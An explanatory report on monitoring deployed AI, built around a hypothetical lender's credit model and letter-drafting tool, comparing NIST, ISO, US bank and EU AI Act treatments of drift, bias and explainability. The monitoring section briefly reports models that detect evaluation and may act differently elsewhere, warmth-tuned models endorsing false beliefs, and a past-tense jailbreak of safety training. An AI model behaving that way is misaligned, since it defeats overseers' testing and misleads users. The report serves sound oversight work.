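# Model drift, algorithmic bias and explainability as risks to monitor after an AI system is deployed

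## Models in use and the work of governing them

Organisations commonly monitor artificial intelligence (AI) systems after deployment for three risks, which are model drift, algorithmic bias and a lack of explainability. Drift is a change in the data, the world or the system that makes a model's earlier test results an unreliable guide to its current performance. Bias, in the broad sense, means that a model treats groups of people differently. A model lacks explainability when nobody can say accurately why it produced a given output. All three problems can appear or grow in a model that passed its tests before release.

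### From past loans to a decision

A hypothetical lender receives 10,000 loan applications a month, 7,000 from group A and 3,000 from group B. These could be two ethnic groups, or people above and below a certain age. A model predicts each applicant's probability of default (failure to repay) within 12 months, which is the typical horizon for a credit score, according to lecture slides by Osterrieder. The lender refuses every applicant whose probability is above a fixed cut-off.

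To build such a model, developers start from loans that the lender made in the past. Each record holds some inputs (income, debts, payment history) and a label, which is the true outcome against which developers check a prediction: here, whether the borrower defaulted. In training, software adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, until the predictions fit the labels as closely as possible. In logistic regression, a standard method in credit scoring, the parameters are weights *w*, one for each input *x*, and the predicted probability is

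p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

The formula converts a weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1. More complex models replace the weighted sum with hundreds of small decision trees or a neural network, which can improve predictions but makes the model harder to explain.

A model may fit old loans well by picking up accidents of that sample, so developers also test it on loans not used in training. The European Union's AI Act distinguishes three sets of data, in definitions that appear on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. Training data are used to fit the parameters, validation data to tune the settings that training doesn't change, and testing data to confirm expected performance before the system goes on the market. Banks use "validation" more broadly. In the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which three US bank regulators issued jointly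 in April, validation is the whole assessment of whether a model performs as expected, how reliable it is and what its limits are. It generally comes before first use, and it also includes outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with what happened. When people in finance speak of a model's validated performance, they normally mean validation in this wider sense.

A deployed model scores live applications, and a cut-off that someone has to choose turns each probability into a yes or a no. Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender 100 and a default costs it 900. An applicant with default probability p then brings an expected gain of 100(1 − p) − 900p, or 100 − 1,000p, which falls to zero at p = 0.10. A lender that cared only about expected profit would refuse everyone above 10%. It could refuse more or fewer people by changing the cut-off, without changing the model.

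This arithmetic works only if the predicted probabilities are accurate as well as correctly ranked. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) separates discrimination from calibration. Discrimination, in the statistical sense, is a model's ability to rank risky applicants above safe ones. Calibration is how closely its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a recession doubled everyone's risk, the ranking would stay the same, and a measure of ranking alone would not detect the problem. But an applicant whom the model scores at 8%, with an apparent expected gain of 20, would now have a true risk of 16% and an expected loss of 60.

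Default, when used as a label, is only a proxy for creditworthiness, as the same paper points out, and its reliability can change over time. Labels also arrive late. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, puts the delay at 30 to 180 days in fraud detection and 12 to 36 months in consumer credit, and calls the interval a blind period. At the invented lender, the outcomes of January's loans are complete only the following January, by which time the lender has decided another 120,000 applications. The lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so some of its errors are hard to measure.

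### What a generative model changes

Unlike the credit model, which produces a number, a generative model produces text, images or code. Suppose the lender also buys a tool built on a large language model (LLM), a generative model for text, to draft letters telling applicants why it refused them. Two different letters can both be acceptable, so there is no single label to compare each draft with. The lender has to write down what an acceptable letter must contain and check the drafts against that.

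The same request can also yield different letters. An LLM writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each possible token *i* it computes a score zᵢ, and the software then usually draws the next token at random, with probability

P(i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

where T, the temperature, is a setting. A high temperature spreads the probability over many tokens; a temperature close to zero puts almost all of it on the token with the highest score. That variation is deliberate. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, describe another kind that nobody intends. The scores themselves fluctuate between identical requests, because servers process requests in batches whose make-up changes, and successive requests may go to different hardware.

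Setting the temperature to zero therefore reduces variation but does not always remove it. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), exact repeats at temperature zero produced distinct outputs in about 24% of runs for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B, both small, old models. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run gave a new answer. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, tested models on financial tasks at temperature zero and found that two small ones gave consistent output every time, while the much larger GPT-OSS-120B did so only 12.5% of the time. They infer that smaller models are more consistent, but the evidence is thin because they tested only five models and the 95% interval around the 12.5% runs from 3.5% to 36%. Both papers call this variation "drift", but a model that varies in the same way every day has not changed, so its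 earlier test results are still as reliable as they were.

Real changes to a system often come from outside the organisation that uses it. Under the AI Act, the provider is the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. A lender that builds its own credit model is both. It is only the deployer of the letter-drafting tool, which the companies behind the tool can alter. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) describes one common way this happens. A program can request a model by a pinned snapshot with a date in its name, or by a moving alias such as "gpt-4o", which the provider may point to newer versions. If the program uses an alias, the system's behaviour can change without any change to the deployer's code.

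It is hard for outsiders to establish how often hosted models change without notice. Chauvin and colleagues sent the one-letter prompt "x" every hour, for more than four months, to 189 hosted endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model). They then compared the average log probabilities of the first token from one day to the next. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year, with none at the 19 endpoints that OpenAI ran. All but three affected open-weight models, whose parameters are public and whose users might expect more stability. The 37 are statistical signals, which cannot be used to distinguish a new model from new server software. When Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers about earlier signals, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of the latter said it makes changes regularly.

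Some changes in a deployed model's behaviour are accidental. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, Anthropic traced worse answers from its Claude models in August and early September 2025 to three infrastructure bugs. It had struggled to distinguish the first complaints from normal variation in user feedback. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) met the same difficulty in a small trial, described in *Test Before You Deploy*. A database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, which they took as a hint of an unannounced infrastructure change. But they ran each prompt only three to five times, and some identical prompts passed in one run and failed in another, so the difference could be due to chance.

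Chishti and colleagues also cite a much-repeated finding that the share of GPT-4's generated code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023, and they present the drop as having occurred within a single version. Chauvin and colleagues point out that the comparison was explicitly between different versions. The finding shows how an update can affect a deployer who relies on an alias, but it is poor evidence of secret changes to a pinned model.

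### Governance, risk and compliance

In many organisations, staff in governance, risk and compliance (GRC) keep track of all this. The industry body OCEG coined the term in 2002, and its *What Is GRC (Governance, Risk, and Compliance)?* defines GRC as the set of capabilities that let an organisation reliably achieve its objectives, address uncertainty and act with integrity. The daily work consists mainly of keeping records and assigning responsibility.

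The basic record is an inventory of models, in development or in use, with enough information about each to understand its risks. The Federal Reserve ranks models by materiality, which combines exposure (how much the business depends on the output) with purpose (what the model is for). Models that rank higher deserve more attention. The lender's credit model would rank near the top because it decides every application.

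A risk register then lists what could go wrong. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, and a register typically records an estimate of both. Next to them stand a control, which is a measure to prevent or catch the problem, and an owner, the person who answers for it. One entry at the lender might look like this:

| Field | Entry for the credit model |
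|---|---|
| Risk | Predicted default probabilities no longer match actual defaults |
| Control | Monthly comparison of predictions with the outcomes that have arrived |
| Alert threshold (the value at which someone must investigate or act) | A gap of two percentage points |
| Owner | Head of credit risk |
| Evidence | Dated reports, and a note of what the owner did about each alert |

Auditors need the last row to see that the control ran and that somebody responded. Under the US guidance, internal audit evaluates whether the bank's practices are rigorous and effective, generally without repeating the validation. The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with the expertise to find faults in a model, the independence to point them out and the standing to get them fixed.

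These are principles, not rules. The regulators say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, and they expect it to be relevant mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They also exclude generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) because they consider both novel and fast-changing. The letter-drafting tool would therefore fall outside the guidance even at a very large bank, and the bank would have to work out suitable controls itself.

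GRC teams have traditionally relied on periodic reviews, which several practitioners think are too slow for AI. Gupta, in *Model drift, data leaks and deepfakes*, describes a large bank whose fraud model no longer matched customers' behaviour and flagged thousands of legitimate transactions before an urgent retraining, though he names neither the bank nor a source. Habayeb, who runs a company that sells monitoring software and so has an interest in the conclusion, argues in *Moving beyond the checklist* that a signed questionnaire cannot prove that a model is fair and robust today. The concern about timing is still sound, because an annual review of the lender's model would come after 120,000 decisions.

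### Monitoring, and why earlier tests cannot replace it

In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The report defines "post-deployment" as the period after an AI system goes into at least partial operation, and "monitoring" as any type of measurement, potentially continuous, such as tracking, evaluation or data collection. It covers only the system and the components that interact with it directly, not wider questions such as how AI affects the economy. It sorts monitoring into six categories.

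The definition of monitoring is broad enough to include both a yearly check and an alarm that runs every second. A reader told that a lender monitors its model therefore learns little without also knowing what the lender measures, how often, and who reads the results. The AI Act's nearest term, "post-market monitoring system", is narrower. It covers what providers do to collect and review experience from use in order to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action.

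Even thorough testing before release has limits. The lender can test its model only on people whose loans are old enough to have outcomes, so the tests cannot reflect later changes in the economy or in who applies. For generative models, Rao and colleagues note that tests take place mostly in controlled settings, which miss the variety of real use, and that the same input can lead to a range of behaviour. Some models can also detect that they are being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they act differently elsewhere.

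The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting mismatch an evaluation gap. Many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) do not measure the ability they are meant to measure, because a model can reach the right answer by a shortcut. Good scores also do not guarantee good behaviour. In one study it cites, developers tuned language models to sound warm, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores hardly changed. Testers also cannot anticipate every kind of request, and other researchers got past safety training merely by putting harmful requests in the past tense. All of this evidence concerns general-purpose AI. For a credit model that returns one number, the argument from dates matters most.

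The earlier tests are still needed once monitoring begins. During the first year that the lender's model is in use, few outcomes are known for the loans it has assessed, so the tests on old loans remain the best evidence of whether its predictions come true.

At this lender, drift would show up as a growing gap between predicted and actual defaults, for instance if 9% of borrowers defaulted in a group for which the model predicted 5%. Bias would show up as a difference between groups A and B in refusals or errors. For example, the model might overstate the risk of group B's applicants, leading the lender to turn away people who would have repaid. Poor explainability would show up when a refused applicant asks why and the lender cites a factor, such as low income, that had little effect on the score.

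## How governance frameworks name drift, bias and explainability

Five documents can help an organisation decide what to monitor. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (AI RMF, 2023) is a general guide to managing AI risk. AI 800-4, the monitoring report by Rao and colleagues, surveys what practitioners monitor and the obstacles they face. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation should manage AI internally. SR 26-2, issued by the Federal Reserve in April 2026, gives US banks guidance on model risk. Only the EU's AI Act is binding law, and its monitoring duties for high-risk systems will not apply before December 2027.

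| Framework | Drift | Bias | Explainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF 1.0 (voluntary) | No heading of its own; falls under "valid and reliable" | One of seven characteristics: fair, with harmful biases managed | One of seven characteristics: explainable and interpretable |
| NIST AI 800-4 (survey, no requirements) | A named barrier under functionality monitoring | No category; a question about unequal harm under large-scale impacts | Part of poor visibility into the model, a problem for all monitoring |
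| ISO/IEC 42001 (voluntary, with certification) | Mentioned in the guidance on operation and monitoring | Fairness, as a possible objective | Transparency and explainability, as a possible objective |
| EU AI Act (binding) | Data on performance throughout the system's life | Indirect, through the rules on data | Indirect, through the rules on transparency |
| SR 26-2 (non-binding guidance) | Outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring | No section of its own | Interpretability measures, as one way to check a model's design |

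### NIST's general framework

NIST wrote the AI RMF for organisations of any size in any sector. Nobody has to use it, and the OECD's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policies, confirms that it is non-binding. Its first half lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system:

- validity and reliability
- safety
- security and resilience
- accountability and transparency
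- explainability and interpretability
- protection of privacy
- fairness, with harmful biases managed

This list includes bias and explainability but not drift. A drifting model would fail the first test, because its predictions may no longer be valid for the people it now assesses. NIST does say that AI differs from ordinary software partly because its data can change "significantly and unexpectedly", affecting the system in ways that are hard to understand.

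NIST's framework separates explainability from interpretability. Explainability concerns the mechanism that produced an output, while interpretability concerns what the output means given the system's purpose. At the lender, an explanation would describe how income and debts combined to produce a score of 12%. To interpret the score, a loan officer would also need to know that 12% is the predicted chance of default within a year and that the cut-off is 10%.

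The second half of the document divides the work into four functions. Govern covers policies and responsibilities across the organisation. Under Map, the organisation establishes what a system is for and whom it could harm. It assesses those risks under Measure and acts on them under Manage.

The three risks become tasks under Measure. Its numbered items include monitoring a system's functionality and behaviour in production (Measure 2.4), explaining and documenting the model (2.9) and evaluating fairness and bias (2.11). Only the first mentions production. The lender could meet the wording of the other two with a single assessment before launch, although Measure 3, a further group of items, covers tracking risks over time. NIST sets no numerical limits, so the lender has to decide what gap between predicted and actual defaults, or between the refusal rates of groups A and B, is too large.

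NIST is replacing version 1.0. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. "SI" stands for super intelligence, which is also the title of the agency's general page on the technology, *Super intelligence* (2017). The picture on that page still shows areas such as health, energy and cars, so only the vocabulary appears to have changed.

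The graphic published with the draft shows the same four functions as before. The instruction about diversity, equity and inclusion does not by itself determine what happens to fairness as a characteristic, because a model can also be biased in a purely statistical sense, such as by overstating one group's risk. An organisation whose policies refer to "the NIST framework" should state which version it means.

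### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies to organisations rather than individual models. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments, internal audits and reviews through which an organisation controls its use of AI. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets these requirements, which is the main practical difference from the AI RMF.

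The organisation must determine what to monitor, how and when, and keep evidence of the results. One annex lists controls, including one on operation and monitoring. According to the accompanying guidance, data drift or concept drift can change a model's performance even if the model has stopped learning. Another annex lists objectives that an organisation may adopt, including fairness and "transparency and explainability". A certificate therefore shows that the lender has a process for choosing and checking its measures, but it is not evidence that the credit model's predictions are accurate or that the model treats groups A and B alike.

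A certificate does not prove compliance with EU law either. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, refers to harmonised standards that give a "presumption of conformity" once the EU has published them in its Official Journal. Other standards give no such presumption. Rao and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by López-Dávila, who compared risk management standards with the Act and found that the ISO standards define "AI system" differently.

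### NIST's survey of monitoring practice

AI 800-4 is a different kind of document, because its purpose was to record what people find difficult about monitoring. Rao and colleagues began with 23 papers that either described real cases of monitoring or advanced its methods. They then followed citations and took suggestions until they had 87. In April and May 2025 they also held three online workshops, one for 33 people from federal agencies, one for 26 outside experts and one for 157 participants from NIST's AI Consortium. (These figures add up to 216, though Rao and colleagues give the total as over 250.) Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations come from notes. Reviewers sorted the workshop statements and excerpts from the papers into six categories of monitoring:

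- **Functionality:** whether the system continues to work as intended
- **Operational:** whether it maintains consistent service across its infrastructure
- **Human factors:** whether it is transparent to people and produces high-quality output
- **Security:** where it is vulnerable to attack and misuse
- **Compliance:** whether it adheres to laws, standards and other rules
- **Large-scale impacts:** whether its wider effects promote human flourishing

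The method partly explains why there are six categories. The reviewers drafted categories themselves and also asked three language models to classify the abstracts of the first papers, in a prompt that suggested about six categories. They combined the results and revised them after the workshops. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap, and the scheme is better read as a convenient way to sort the field than as a finding about its structure.

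The counts also varied by source, with human factors making up a larger share of the workshop statements and security a larger share of the literature. People were mostly unsure how to monitor functionality, but for compliance they were mostly unsure what to monitor.

In this scheme, "detecting performance degradation and drift" is one of three barriers under functionality, and workshop participants asked how to detect when a model becomes stale. The other two barriers, which are closely related, are a shortage of reliable true outcomes to compare with and the effort of tracking performance over long periods.

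The report covers explainability elsewhere, among the challenges that affect every category of monitoring. One is poor visibility and transparency, including a lack of direct visibility into a model's data, components and reasoning. Participants raised the "explainability of behavior" in connection with harm, and asked whether there was a way to backtrack after harm had occurred.

On this view, monitoring should detect drift, while a lack of explainability makes other problems harder to trace. Suppose refusals in group B doubled in a month. The lender could see the increase without explaining individual scores, but staff would take longer to find the cause if they did not know which inputs had raised the scores.

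Bias has no category in the codebook, which defines the six categories and illustrates them with sample quotations. The closest match elsewhere in the report is a question under large-scale impacts about how to see that certain groups "aren't disproportionately experiencing an adverse event". That question concerns incidents and their wider effects, so a routine comparison of refusal rates fits poorly there. The lender could just as well file the comparison under functionality, if it suspects that the model overstates group B's risk, or under compliance, if it is concerned about discrimination law.

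AI 800-4 has no category for bias, although its bibliography includes a study of how automated content moderation suppresses speech related to people's identity. The categories reflect what participants and papers happened to discuss, mainly about generative AI, so the lack of a bias category is weak evidence about how often bias occurs. NIST's *New Report*, a short web summary of AI 800-4, includes drift among its highlighted barriers but does not mention bias or explainability. An organisation that built its monitoring plan from the summary could leave out both.

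### US bank guidance

SR 26-2, issued by the Federal Reserve and the two other bank regulators, is closer to the lender's daily work. It divides validation into conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring.

Conceptual soundness concerns the model's design, including its assumptions and choice of data. Reviewers can examine the theory behind some models. For others, the regulators mention interpretability briefly, suggesting that "interpretability measures" or a comparison with other models may be more practical. These methods are meant to help the bank check its own model. Any duty to explain a decision to an applicant comes from other laws.

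One form of outcomes analysis is back-testing, in which a bank compares past predictions with actual outcomes. If the differences stay beyond thresholds the bank has set, it may need to adjust, recalibrate or redevelop the model. Recalibration corrects only the predicted probabilities, while redevelopment means rebuilding the model.

In ongoing monitoring, the bank evaluates whether the model still works as it should, given that the bank's business, customers or market may have changed or the data may have become less relevant. These changes are causes of drift, and some are visible long before outcomes are known. For example, if the bank begins to advertise to students, the ages and incomes of its applicants will change within weeks, but the bank will need a year to learn how many of them default.

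The regulators also mention overlays, which are corrections that a bank applies to a model's output. Suppose the model predicted that 6% of the lender's borrowers would default, but 9% do. Until it has a better model, the lender might multiply every predicted probability by 1.5. With the cut-off still at 10%, it would now refuse everyone with an original score above about 6.7%. If 10% of group A's applicants and 20% of group B's have original scores between 6.7% and 10%, the overlay adds 700 refusals a month in group A and 600 in group B, even though group B has less than half as many applicants. A correction that is right on average can therefore widen the disparity (the measured difference between the groups).

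None of the three components specifically includes a check for this. The regulators define model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences, and their examples are financial loss, errors in financial statements and flawed decisions by the bank. The examples don't include harm to a wrongly refused applicant, although that harm could have financial consequences for the bank if the applicant sued. Discrimination law applies separately.

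The regulators promise not to criticise banks for departing from the guidance, but according to a footnote they may still act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from insufficient management of model risk. A bank is therefore free to use other methods, but it remains answerable for the results. Although the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, its principles still apply to other kinds of AI, so they would cover a credit model built from decision trees or a neural network.

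SR 26-2 replaced SR 11-7, guidance from April 2011. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, developed the 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve, and the third regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, adopted it in 2017 (OCC bulletin *Model Risk Management*, 2026).

The older guidance had the same three components of validation but called for a review of each model at least once a year. Under SR 26-2, the frequency and scope of monitoring reports depend on the nature of the model, its materiality and the availability of new data or methods. The OCC had already clarified in 2025 that the older guidance did not require community banks to validate their models annually. SR 26-2 also narrows the definition of a model to "complex" quantitative methods, which excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic.

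The same OCC bulletin withdrew a 1997 document on credit scoring models, including its appendix on safety, soundness and compliance. National banks that use such models now have the general principles of SR 26-2 instead.

In April 2026 the regulators also planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management and banks' use of AI, including the generative and agentic systems they had just excluded. The OCC (2026) has since published a framework for its examiners on banks' use of "super intelligence" in ordinary business, such as credit decisions, fraud detection and customer service. Its 16 components include extensions to model risk management and performance monitoring. Bias and explainability appear in none of the 16 headings, though compliance and transparency each appear in one. The letter-drafting tool that SR 26-2 leaves out would probably come under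 this newer framework if a national bank used it.

### Binding duties in the EU

The AI Act's monitoring duties apply to high-risk systems, a legal category that includes many systems used for decisions about employment, education and credit. If the lender operates in the EU, its credit model is one of them, and the lender has the duties of both a provider and a deployer because it fills both roles.

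Article 72 of the AI Act requires a provider to set up and document a post-market monitoring system in proportion to the technology and its risks (European Commission, AI Act Service Desk, *Article 72*, amended version). Through this system, the provider must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the AI system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data must allow the provider to evaluate whether the AI system still meets the Act's requirements for high-risk AI. The provider must also have a written monitoring plan, which forms part of the technical documentation.

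Article 72 contains none of the words "drift", "bias" and "explainability". It covers the three risks through the requirements that the provider has to keep checking:

- Under Article 15, a system must have an appropriate level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout its life. A model that has drifted may no longer do so.
- Article 10 obliges providers to examine their data for certain biases and take measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them.
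- Article 13 requires enough transparency for deployers to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately.

The link is weakest for bias. Article 10 mainly concerns the data developers use to build and test a model, so a provider could argue that it has complied even if the model's decisions later become more unequal. The amended Act also gives providers and deployers a legal ground, under strict conditions, for using sensitive personal data to look for bias.

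Under Article 26(5) (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 26*), deployers must also monitor the system's operation on the basis of the provider's instructions for use and, where relevant, inform the provider. If a deployer believes that the system could present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act. After a serious incident, it must inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

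How useful this monitoring is depends heavily on the instructions. If a lender bought a credit model whose instructions did not mention error rates by group, Article 26(5) would give the lender little help in deciding what to compare.

If EU financial services law regulates a financial institution's internal governance, the institution fulfils its monitoring duty as a deployer by complying with those rules. This would normally cover banks, but not lenders outside those rules. The provision refers to the monitoring duty and does not expressly remove the duties to suspend a risky system and report it. When institutions under the same rules are providers, they may also add the elements of Article 72 to their existing monitoring systems, as long as the level of protection is equivalent.

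Article 26 also requires deployers to keep the logs that a high-risk system generates automatically for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The lender has to wait 12 months to learn whether a borrower has defaulted, so if it deleted the logs after six months and had no other copy of its predictions, it could not compare them with the outcomes.

These duties were due to apply to credit models from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to the law firm Cooley, stand-alone high-risk systems, which include the lender's credit model, now have until 2 December 2027. AI in regulated products, such as toys and medical devices, has until 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 26* page gives the same two dates for deployers. Their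 duties have not otherwise changed, since the list of amendments in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) includes none to Article 26.

The European Union says the delay happened mainly because the technical standards that would show providers how to comply were late, as were the national arrangements for governing the system and assessing conformity. This made compliance more of a burden than legislators had expected.

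The original Article 72 required the Commission to adopt a binding act with a template for the monitoring plan by 2 February 2026. The amended version requires it to issue guidance, including a template, by 2 September 2027. If the Commission takes until that deadline, the lender will have three months between the template and the start of its duties. That is enough time to fill in the template, but not to observe a full year of loan outcomes as a baseline.

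According to Cooley, a high-risk system that was lawfully on the market before the relevant new date can continue without additional obligations unless its design changes significantly, in which case all the duties apply. A lender already using its model before December 2027 might therefore take on those duties only when it redesigns the model, perhaps in response to drift. The lender would need legal advice on whether retraining the same model on newer loans counts as a significant change. If it does, the lender has a reason to delay retraining.

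## What model drift is

A change in the data, the world or the system counts as model drift only if it makes the earlier test results unreliable. Before deciding whether to retrain its model, a lender needs to know what has changed and whether those results are still reliable.

### Changes in inputs and outcomes

Let X stand for an applicant's inputs and Y for the outcome, where Y = 1 means default. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of every combination of the two. It has two equivalent factorisations:

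P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) P(X)

P(X,Y) = P(X|Y) P(Y)

P(X) describes who applies. A credit model estimates P(Y|X), the probability of default for people with given inputs. P(Y) is the base rate, the share of people who default. P(X|Y) describes the typical inputs of defaulters and of non-defaulters.

*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) classifies shifts by which of the terms P(X), P(Y), P(Y|X) and P(X|Y) change. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. In label shift, the distribution of outcomes, P(Y), changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. In concept drift, P(Y|X) and P(X|Y) both change, so the relation between inputs and outcomes changes.

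Suppose that the lender's model had only one input, which is whether a borrower missed a payment on any debt in the past year. In the old data, 200 of every 1,000 borrowers had missed one, and 16 of them defaulted (8%). Another 16 defaults came from the remaining 800 (2%). Each kind of shift would change these figures differently:

| Situation | Borrowers with a missed payment, per 1,000 | Their default rate | Default rate of the others | Defaults per 1,000 |
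|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old data | 200 | 8% | 2% | 32 |
| Covariate shift: advertising attracts more people who have missed payments | 400 | 8% | 2% | 44 |
| Label shift: defaults double in a downturn, but defaulters look the same as before | 210 | 15.2% | 4.1% | 64 |
| Concept drift: higher interest rates hurt people who had always paid on time | 200 | 8% | 4% | 48 |

After the covariate shift, defaults rise by more than a third, but the model's predictions of 8% and 2% are still right. Real models are less reliable than this example, because they fit worst for the kinds of people who were rare in the training data, and a shift may bring in many such people.

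After the label shift, both predictions are about half the true figure. This follows from Bayes' theorem, P(Y|X) = P(X|Y)P(Y) / P(X). If defaulters have the same mix of inputs as before but are twice as common, an applicant with any given inputs is more likely to default.

*Shift Happens* (2021) explains that anyone who knows the new base rate can correct for label shift. With two outcomes, the correction multiplies the predicted odds of default by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old. Here the ratio is about 2.07, which raises a predicted default risk of 8% to 15.2%. Concept drift has no such formula, because the relation has changed in an unknown way.

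Pure label shift is probably rare in lending. It fits cases where the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms, but in credit a person's finances mostly cause the default. González and colleagues also warn that it is hard to verify that P(X|Y) has stayed the same. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy as a common example of concept drift, and a real recession would probably change which borrowers default as well as how many.

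A lender may also be unable to tell the kinds of drift apart while outcomes are missing. In the table, the label shift raises the number of borrowers with a missed payment from 200 to 210 and the number who default from 32 to 64. A small covariate shift could also raise missed payments to 210, but would raise defaults only to 33. The lender can count the 210 immediately, but has to wait a year to learn whether 33 or 64 of the 1,000 borrowers default. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) makes the general point that, under its assumptions, nobody can distinguish label shift from covariate shift using data alone.

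### Changes in the system

*Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) describes a system's configuration as six parts: the code, the data, the definitions of the inputs, the model's parameters, the prompt (if there is one) and the environment in which the software runs. The system's behaviour depends on all six. The world and any of these parts can change independently. It matters which has changed, because retraining is the wrong response to a broken data feed.

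Suppose the feed that supplies applicants' incomes fails and the software records each missing income as zero. The applicants are the same people as before, but the data now contains many more zero incomes. The distribution of inputs has changed, as in covariate shift, but P(Y|X) has changed as well because a recorded zero no longer reliably means that the applicant earns nothing. González and colleagues give a damaged sensor as an example of covariate shift, which is correct only if the faulty readings have the same relation to the outcome as the good ones.

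A redefined field does similar harm but is harder to notice. If the credit bureau began to report income after tax instead of before it, every figure would still look plausible. Yang, Karstens and colleagues measured the effect of such a change in *AI Gone Astray*, using models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. With intensive care records from one Boston hospital, they trained the models on patients from 2008–2010 and tested them on later patients. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis scores higher than one who doesn't. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

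The AUROC of a neural network that used roughly the same inputs as a commercial model from Epic Systems, a maker of medical records software, fell from 0.729 to 0.525 by 2017–2019. In October 2015 the hospital had switched to a new version of its diagnosis codes, which was not in the network's training data. When Yang and colleagues removed the codes and retrained the network, its AUROC fell only from 0.716 to 0.671. The codes had contributed almost nothing to its performance. With patients from all years mixed together, the network's AUROC was 0.787 with the codes and 0.783 without them. The experiment used replicas, and it doesn't show how the performance of Epic's own model changed over time or how much of the decline a hospital could have prevented by retraining.

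People can also start filling in a field differently without anyone redefining it. *From prediction to practice* describes a model that predicted which patients would miss an MRI appointment. For 13 months it ran on live appointments without influencing them, and its AUROC was 0.61, compared with 0.65 in validation. Its most useful input was the reason for the appointment, which staff had left as "None Given" in about 13–15% of the earlier records but only 5–6% of the later ones.

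The lender can itself change P(X) by offering loans to a new group, such as the self-employed. This also changes P(Y|X) if self-employed people default more often than employees with the same recorded income, perhaps because their income varies more from month to month.

Changes on the provider's side cause the most trouble for the letter-drafting tool. In Alenezi's scheme, Anthropic's 2025 infrastructure bugs count as changes to the environment, while an update to newer parameters counts as a change to the model. A deployer often cannot tell which has happened. In either case, the lender ran its earlier tests on a system it no longer uses, and it has to repeat them to learn whether the letters have become worse, better or just different.

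Some updates could also matter legally. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes requiring US government agencies to follow a new procedure when an update to an AI system amounts to amending the rule the system applies. The proposal concerns public agencies, but its reasoning also applies to lenders, since applicants with identical finances might receive different decisions before and after an update.

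### When a change is not a loss of performance

During the first wave of COVID-19, Epic's sepsis model produced many more alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the three weeks before each health system's first case with the three weeks after. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%, and the number of daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363, even though the hospitals had a third fewer patients.

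The study did not measure accuracy, so this apparent drift may have another explanation. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and even a model that worked perfectly would have flagged a larger share of them. The University of Michigan paused its alerts after nurses complained. That may have been sensible regardless of accuracy, since even correct alerts are disruptive when staff have no time for them.

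If the lender's refusal rate rises from 20% to 30% in a month, the model may have drifted, or it may be responding correctly to riskier applicants.

### Three hard cases

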